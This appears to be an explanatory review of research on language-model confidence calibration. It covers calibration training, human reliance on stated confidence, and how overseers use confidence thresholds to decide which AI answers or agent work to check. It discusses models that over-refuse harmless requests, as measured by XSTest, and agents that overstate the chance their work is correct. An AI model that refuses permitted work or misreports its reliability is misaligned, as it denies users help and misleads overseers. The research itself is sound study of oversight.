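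Honest confidence should also be consistent between attempts. If a model answers "1912" with 90% confidence in one attempt and "1915" with 90% in another, its total confidence is too high, because at most one of those dates can be right. Damani and colleagues checked this by adding up the average confidence the model gave to each different answer to a question. The total shouldn't exceed 1. For the RLCR model, it was close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar kinds of question it was often above 1, so the model could still be confident in contradictory answers. Even there, calibration training made the model more consistent, since the RLVR model's total was further from 1.

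### Preferences and safety

Training with a scoring rule or a reward for abstaining doesn't teach a model what people want or which requests are dangerous. If calibration training makes answers safer, it must do so indirectly, for instance by making the model more cautious in general.

van Niekerk and colleagues looked for side effects of this kind in RLSF. They used prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models are too cautious, and had GPT-4o compare the responses of models before and after training.

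| Training prompts | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K and MultiArith) | 50.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 51.8% |
| XSTest | 63.2% |

The first two results are close to the 50% expected if training had made no difference. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that RLSF on ordinary tasks didn't noticeably change how the models respond to sensitive prompts. The researchers go further and conclude that RLSF doesn't amplify safety-related biases. But a win rate measures only how often the judge preferred a model's response overall. If a model became worse on some prompts and better on others, its win rate could still be about 50%.

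The 63.2% is doubtful evidence of better safety. The researchers interpret it that way because training on XSTest reinforced the model's cautious tendencies, but XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated safety, such as refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is more cautious but not safer. Judging whether the change was an improvement requires knowing how often the model refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones, before and after training. The model had also trained on prompts from the test itself, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond to other sensitive requests.

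Even a clear improvement on XSTest would be weak evidence about calibration, because RLSF rewards confidence. Its training on XSTest favours whichever response the model was already most certain of, so it would probably strengthen any existing inclination to refuse or comply.

The same study contains some evidence that training a model to please people can make it less accurate and more overconfident, even when the reward model predicts people's choices very well. The researchers also trained Qwen and Gemma with a reward model built from human preferences. On a mathematics test, that reward model chose the response people preferred in 97% of pairs, compared with 76% and 81% for the ones built from RLSF's confidence rankings. Yet in all four arithmetic comparisons, training with the human-preference model lowered accuracy and raised ECE. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.8% and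 its ECE rose from 0.429 to 0.512.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a calibration reward, then compare how the two versions handle harmful requests, detailed instructions and users who insist on a wrong answer. The RLCR and EPICAR experiments did not make this comparison, and used only questions whose answers a program or another model could mark. Yeom and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would work in more subjective areas, such as legal reasoning or creative writing, where it is harder to define what a model doesn't know. Calibration training could plausibly reduce sycophancy, because a model that adopts a user's mistake with high confidence would lose reward. But the model would learn to avoid this only if its training included users who were wrong, and RLCR's training questions came from HotpotQA and a collection of mathematics problems.

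## Do people rely on a model more wisely when its confidence is calibrated?

In the experiment that tested this most directly, people made better decisions with an AI whose displayed confidence matched its accuracy than with an overconfident or underconfident one. Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how people interpret the confidence and whether they can do better than the model when it is unsure.

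These experiments measure three outcomes that can change separately. Trust is what people say about a model, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is what they do with its answers, and decision accuracy is how often their own final answers are right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a user accepts every answer. After a warning, the user rejects 20 of the answers, 6 of which are wrong. The user now accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 30, but 6 in 20 is the model's usual error rate, so the user has become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the user relied on the model appropriately, most of the rejected answers would be wrong.

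### When the displayed confidence is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence it showed was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then judged thirty more, without learning which answers were right.

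Misuse here means following the AI when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right.

| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

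People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident. Both errors reduced the gain in accuracy by about the same amount. People working alone got 65.1% of such photographs right. If all three groups started at that level, the group with the calibrated AI reached about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%, while the other two reached about 72%.

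The misuse and disuse rates are more useful for comparing the groups than as absolute figures. If a group rejected 73% of right advice and accepted 28% of wrong advice, it would have adopted at most 28% of all the advice, not 57%. The rates must therefore be shares of different sets of decisions.

Most participants didn't notice the miscalibration. Only 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI recognised its underconfidence. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups either, so a survey wouldn't have revealed the miscalibration, even though it changed what people did.

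The AI in this experiment was a script with prepared answers, not a language model. It was also calibrated only on average, because Li and colleagues set its average confidence and let the value for each photograph vary by up to 15 points from that average. The experiment is good evidence that the overall level of confidence matters, but it doesn't show how much people gain from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

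Calibration training can leave a model underconfident, as RLCR did on common-sense questions. Users might then reject good answers.

### Warning people about the problem

If people can't see that an AI is overconfident, one remedy is to tell them. Li and colleagues tried this with another 126 people. Before the practice photographs, they told each participant whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave the right answer after each practice photograph and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of practice.

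With the warning, about three-quarters of the participants who had a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. Among those with the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the warning. People given the same support with a calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although its accuracy hadn't changed and they could in principle have taken ten points off every confidence value and used it as before. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, twice the real gap. Even so, the results favour correcting a model's confidence before people see it over asking them to correct it themselves.

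Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar trade-off with advice written by GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with the words the model was least certain of highlighted, or in a version that guided them without stating the answer.

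These measures made people rely less on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting uncertain words changed reliance least and worsened people's impressions of the advice. Withholding the answer encouraged people to keep their own good answers but slowed them down considerably. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one. Each participant answered only four questions, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use these cues with practice.

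### What readers infer from a model's wording

Most users see only a model's words, so they have to guess the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. None of these is a reasoning model. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' token-level confidence, which participants never saw.

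| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to think the answers were more accurate than they were. The gap in AUROC between the models and the readers may be somewhat exaggerated, because the formula printed in the paper gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer receive the same estimate, and people often repeat round numbers.

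In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically about 115 words, far shorter than many reasoning traces. If the effect holds at greater lengths, a long trace could make an answer more believable without making it easier to judge.

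The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low token-level confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result is encouraging, but it only simulates a system that consistently matches its wording to its confidence. No participant used such a system, so none had the chance to learn that its hedges were informative.

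Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. The reason is that most participants knew too little to improve on the model. Suppose a user replaces a share *s* of a model's answers, and that the model is right on a fraction *m* of those while the user is right on a fraction *h*. The user's overall accuracy then differs from the model's by

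*s* × (*h* − *m*)

Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants replaced 18% of the models' answers. They were right on 33% of those questions and the models were right on 39%, so the replacements lowered overall accuracy by about one point. A person who could always look up the right answer would have raised accuracy by 11 points by checking the same questions. Calibrated confidence can help people choose which answers to check, but they need some other source of information to correct them.

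### Training a model with a reader in mind

Researchers can train a model on how readers respond to its answers, instead of matching its wording to its confidence afterwards. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), one model answers trivia questions and another plays a listener, which accepts or rejects each answer according to how convincing it sounds. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. The answering model can therefore improve by sounding sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong, without stating its confidence as a number.

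The training also worked with human listeners. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and about as many right ones. Appropriate reliance should look like this, whereas the warnings and disclaimers mostly made people more suspicious of everything. The trained model also said "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong. However, the human test measured which answers people accepted, not what they would have done after rejecting one.

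*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole paragraphs. The model learns to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" beside individual claims. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when a reader can use the paragraph to give well-calibrated answers to related questions. RLCR instead rewards the model for the accuracy of the number it states. In tests, human readers made better-calibrated predictions with the trained Llama 2 model than with versions trained for factual accuracy, and the model was about as accurate as those versions.

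Both methods used ordinary language models, so their results don't show how people would respond to a calibrated model that also displays a long reasoning trace. The results are still stronger evidence than the simulated matching by Steyvers and colleagues, because people judged text that a trained model had written.

### The same phrase in different languages

Even a model that hedges in the right places can mislead readers who interpret the hedges differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person saw difficult geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Half the questions were in English and half in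 the person's other language.

Separately, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to answer thousands of multiple-choice questions in each language and say how certain it was. They then multiplied how often its most confident replies were wrong by how often people relied on confident wording.

| Language | GPT-4o's confident replies that were wrong | How often people relied on confident wording | Product |
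|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the product the overreliance risk. It is an estimate rather than observed behaviour, because participants never saw a complete answer and the two percentages come from different questions. It also assumes that people would be as likely to rely on a confident reply when it is wrong as when it is right, though in practice some wrong answers would look wrong to them.

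The comparison between languages is more informative than the size of the risk. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers usually do in writing, and 59% of its expressions of certainty there were weak. Yet the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, apparently because they treated the hedge as ordinary politeness or style. A developer who tests a model's wording only on English readers could therefore misjudge how Japanese readers will use it. Even a hedge that perfectly matched the model's internal certainty could fail to make those readers more careful.

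### How a display changes what people check

The way an interface presents confidence can also change people's behaviour. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. Everyone saw the same answers, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays:

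- The plain display gave no information about uncertainty.
- The output-level display had a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole response, which the model had stated itself.
- The relation-level display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The token-level display coloured individual words according to their token probabilities.

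| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Output-level | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Relation-level | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Token-level | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Colouring the words raised people's agreement with the model to 73%, from 67% with the plain display. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong, so the colours seem to have made the answers more persuasive without helping people judge them. One possible reason is that token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is. A fluent but false sentence may have few coloured words, which readers could take as a sign that it is true.

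The relation-level diagram didn't raise agreement, but it led people to check answers on their own less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the plain display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The exact size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain. The paper's breakdown for the same group gives only 12% when the model was right and 20% when it was wrong, and the overall figure should lie between these.

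People should be able to skip some checks safely if a model's confidence is calibrated, so less checking isn't necessarily a bad result. The remaining checks also seem to have been better aimed. With the diagram, people searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. With the plain display, there was no significant difference. But half of the model's answers were wrong, and nothing suggests that the scores in the diagram were reliable enough to replace a search.

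Decision accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been overconfident and the questions very hard. To reflect how current methods behave, they deliberately did not choose answers with good uncertainty scores. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the scores' quality. A calibrated score might have worked better in the same bar or diagram.

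### Probabilities or explanations?

People may also need to see why a model gave an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations in three studies of science and engineering students.

In the smallest study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice, while their confidence hardly changed. The explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

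Another 100 students solved ten harder puzzles of the same kind, six of which the AI got right. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's choice got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. Students who saw probabilities for every option scored highest, and those who saw written explanations, heatmaps or only the AI's choice scored somewhat lower, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations. With only 20 students in each group, that difference also fell just short of significance.

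Explanations did much better in the last study, where 80 students answered ten LSAT logic questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
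| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Only this group scored above the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal problems because readers can follow the logic and see where it fails, whereas students had to translate explanations of visual puzzles back into shapes.

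Probabilities may have failed to help people on the LSAT questions because they were miscalibrated. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so people had little warning of its errors. The probabilities for the visual puzzles came from a network built for such puzzles, which spread them more evenly. The study therefore shows that overconfident probabilities are a poor aid to logical reasoning, but it doesn't show that calibrated ones would be too. The tasks and the quality of the explanations changed along with the models, so the study can't isolate the effect of calibration. The researchers also chose the questions so that the AI would get four in ten wrong.

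Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. These studies also used short arguments for an answer, rather than the longer traces in which a reasoning model may consider and reject alternatives.

### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

An explanation can expose an error only if people read it critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. Each of the 800 participants saw one image and a description of a social situation, with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it intact and edited the rest to skip a necessary step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They also randomly varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "clearly" or "definitely"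 in a confident one.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. They gave the last two answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
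| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who reported an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust less (−0.45), but these correlations were weaker. Park and colleagues infer that trust mainly reflects whether people like the conclusion, not whether the reasoning is sound. The correlation can't show whether people trust a model because they agree with it or agree because its reasoning persuaded them, and each person answered the trust and agreement questions moments apart.

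The experiment does show that errors reduce trust when people notice them. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning. Missing steps are the greatest concern, because people overlooked about 60% of them and they were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. When asked to find the errors, those models caught between 30% and 68% of the missing steps, so a second model may not catch what a human reader overlooks.

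A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 40.5% of the time with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. These averages appear to include intact reasoning, since the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some real errors. People examined confidently worded reasoning less critically, but their agreement and reported trust in the model hardly changed with tone.

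The researchers assigned the tone without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, much as an uncalibrated model might. If a model hedged mainly where its reasoning was weak, the same sensitivity to tone could draw people's attention to those weak points. This would help least with errors the model makes confidently. The experiment used moral judgements, which have no agreed right answer for confidence to match, so repeating it with mathematical or medical reasoning would better test whether calibrated wording helps people find mistakes.

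## When can an overseer use stated confidence to decide what to check?

People are poor at judging a model's answers from their wording, but an overseer who has a confidence figure for each answer can check those below a cutoff and accept the rest. This saves money only if the figure is accurate near the cutoff and separates likely errors from likely right answers, and if checks catch errors. It works best for large numbers of similar questions whose answers someone can verify.

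### The threshold rule

Suppose a check costs 1 unit and catches every error, while accepting a wrong answer costs 4 units. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, accepting it costs 4 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 1 when *p* is above 0.75, so the overseer should accept answers above 75% confidence and check those below. In general,

threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a wrong answer)

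DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that when confidence is perfectly calibrated, this threshold has the lowest expected cost.

Overconfidence leads an overseer to accept too many answers without checking them. Suppose accepting a wrong answer loses 4 units and checking an answer uses 1, so the overseer accepts answers with stated confidence above 75%. If a model gets only 70% of its 90%-confidence answers right, accepting them loses an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units each, compared with 1 for checking. If the model instead overstates its confidence by 10 points on every answer, the overseer accepts every answer that is more than 65% likely to be right.

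### Why calibration matters most near the threshold

Miscalibration costs the overseer something only if it changes the decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the exact loss. In this example it is

4 × |share right − 0.75|

when the stated confidence and the true share fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Overseer's decision | Avoidable loss per answer |
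|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Accepts, rightly | 0 |
| 78% | 70% | Accepts, but should check | 0.2 |
| 70% | 85% | Checks, but should accept | 0.4 |
| 60% | 30% | Checks, rightly | 0 |

A model's average calibration error is a poor guide to how much an overseer will lose. In the table, the largest error, 30 points, causes no loss, while an error of 8 points does. The loss also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer lost the overseer ten times as much as a check, the confidence threshold for skipping a check would be 90%, and the overconfidence in the first row would lose the overseer a full unit per answer.

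An overseer can correct for miscalibration by changing the threshold for accepting answers instead of adjusting the stated confidence. If answers stated at 92% are right 75% of the time, the overseer can accept only those above 92%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this works as well as recalibration, provided that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. Both methods need the same marked answers.

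### Why calibration isn't enough

Three hypothetical models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and all three are perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Checks | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 96% on 50 answers, 64% on the other 50 | 50 | 2 | 58 |
| 100% on the 80 right answers, 0% on the 20 wrong ones | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first model's confidence gives the overseer no information beyond the model's average accuracy. The second model's confidence saves 22 units because it separates answers worth accepting from answers worth checking. This separation is useful only if the two groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A model that stated 84% on half of its answers and 76% on the rest would also have some discrimination, but both figures are above the threshold, so the overseer would accept everything and lose 80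 units again.

Answers with the same stated confidence can need different treatment from the overseer, even when that confidence is well calibrated. Suppose that half of the answers stated at 80% concern routine cases and are right 98% of the time, while the other half concern unusual cases and are right 62% of the time. Accepting them all gives an expected loss of 0.8 units per answer. Checking only the unusual cases would reduce this to 0.54, but a confidence threshold can't separate them from the routine ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation in accuracy among answers with the same confidence grouping loss. Ordinary recalibration can't reduce it, but calibrating separately within subgroups can.

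### Should the model decide when to ask for help?

An overseer could let the model choose which decisions to pass to a person, instead of reading a confidence figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model predicted the outcome of a case, then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a person. In most runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind, such as 91%.

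The researchers used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although the models' actual average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. The self-estimates and the thresholds were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, yet was among the most reluctant to act, while GPT-5-mini had a self-estimate of 80% and acted readily. With only eight models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship,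 but an overseer can't infer one from the other. Kumaran found similar variation when he let models withdraw their answers to factual questions. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B were about equally accurate (64% and 65%), but GPT-4o withdrew 72% of its answers and Qwen3 withdrew 9%.

Telling a model the penalties for answering wrongly and for escalating can help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should answer only if it is at least 75% confident. They then counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

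| Change to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy given in the prompt to compare expected costs. The model learned to apply the threshold rule with almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision left out of its training. But it had not learned to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at this cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

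Models seem to make worse use of their own confidence than of an accuracy figure given in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and the share of questions they answered changed little, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

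The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. An overseer is therefore better off applying the threshold than leaving it to the model, but this can still work less well than checking everything if the stated confidence is too high.

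*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), found that models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which seems to contradict this. Models received a series of offers to attempt coding tasks, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The stakes never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether models adapt to a higher penalty. The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its own decisions, which makes it easier for those decisions to look rational. Both studies found that the stated probabilities were too high.

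### When a check misses errors

The 75% threshold assumes that checks catch every error. If a check catches only a share *d* of errors and never rejects a right answer, it is worth its cost only when confidence is below

1 − 1 / (4 × *d*)

A check that catches half of the errors is worth running only when confidence is below 50%, and one that catches a quarter is never worth running. An overseer whose checks are this weak may do better to discard doubtful answers than to check or accept them.

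Checking a model's answers doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers assess GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, they were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model also suggested what to research, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Researching the questions also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

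These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and specialists would presumably catch more errors. But overseers are most likely to want a model's help with questions they can't easily answer themselves. Before relying on the threshold rule, overseers could test their checks on answers known to be right or wrong.

### New questions and rare disasters

The rule also depends on the model being calibrated on the questions the overseer asks. In *Act or Escalate?*, GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was within 2 points of its actual accuracy, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of comments.

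An overseer can detect when stated confidence stops matching accuracy by checking a random sample of the high-confidence answers that would otherwise go unchecked. Checking only low-confidence answers would miss this problem. If 50 answers stated at 90% confidence contain about 15 errors instead of the expected 5, the stated confidence is no longer accurate.

Random samples are much less useful for rare, very harmful errors. If a wrong drug dose were 2,000 times as bad as having to do a check, the confidence threshold for skipping a check would be 99.95%, which a model that states whole percentages can't express. The overseer would need about 6,000 marked answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 2,000. Calibration scores don't help either, because they count a fatal dose and a misspelt name equally. Where a mistake could be disastrous, the overseer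 should check every answer, whatever its stated confidence.

### Agents that use tools

Many models now work as agents, taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, before they answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that search and code had opposite effects on confidence. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a tool it was only prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups.

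| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. That is plausible, but all the search questions were about facts and all the code questions about mathematics, so the subject matter may explain some of the difference. For an overseer using a 75% threshold, the direction of the change matters less than the level of confidence, because every average in the table is above 75%. The rule would therefore accept many of these errors with either tool.

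The researchers also trained search agents with a calibration reward. A right answer with confidence *q* scores 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²), and a wrong one scores −β₂ × *q*², so every right answer scores higher than any wrong one. Reporting honest confidence gives the highest expected score only if the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal. On a set of obscure factual questions not used in training, the calibration reward lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.44 to 0.15 without reducing accuracy. On HotpotQA, which was used in training, ECE fell only from 0.42 to 0.33. RLCR's reward gave the 3-billion-parameter model a much lower ECE on Natural Questions, but the model's accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

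These results cover small models and short answers that a program can grade. They don't show how confident an agent should be in a long report built from dozens of searches.

### Long tasks

Small chances of error add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 75% would require each step to be right 99.4% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, and their errors aren't independent, so an overseer can't just multiply the confidence figures for each step and needs a calibrated estimate for the whole task to decide what to check.

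Current evidence suggests that agents are bad at estimating how likely their work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks completed correctly | AUROC |
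|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Recalibration reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but it couldn't make them better at separating successes from failures. Most of the corrected estimates would presumably be close to 35%, so an overseer who checks every answer with an estimate below 75% would check nearly everything. That is the right decision, but the overseer could have made it from the average success rate alone.

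Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates and made them better calibrated. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally for good and bad work. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad work, which would help an overseer find failures, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. An overseer could not rely on agreement between models instead of checking the work. When the three models estimated their chances of success before starting, they all predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

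Changes in confidence during a task are also hard to interpret. When Kaddour and colleagues had a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 monitor the work, its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point. The drop was about the same for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its confidence after every action, on easier programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models were no better than others at predicting success. Newer agents may do better, but an overseer shouldn't treat rising confidence as a sign of progress without testing whether the two are related.

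Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that even a calibrated probability of failure doesn't show whether stepping in would help, because some tasks will fail whatever the overseer does.

### Questions whose answers nobody can verify

Neither calibration scores nor checks work when nobody can tell whether an answer is right, as with a forecast for 2050 or a question about the best design for a building.

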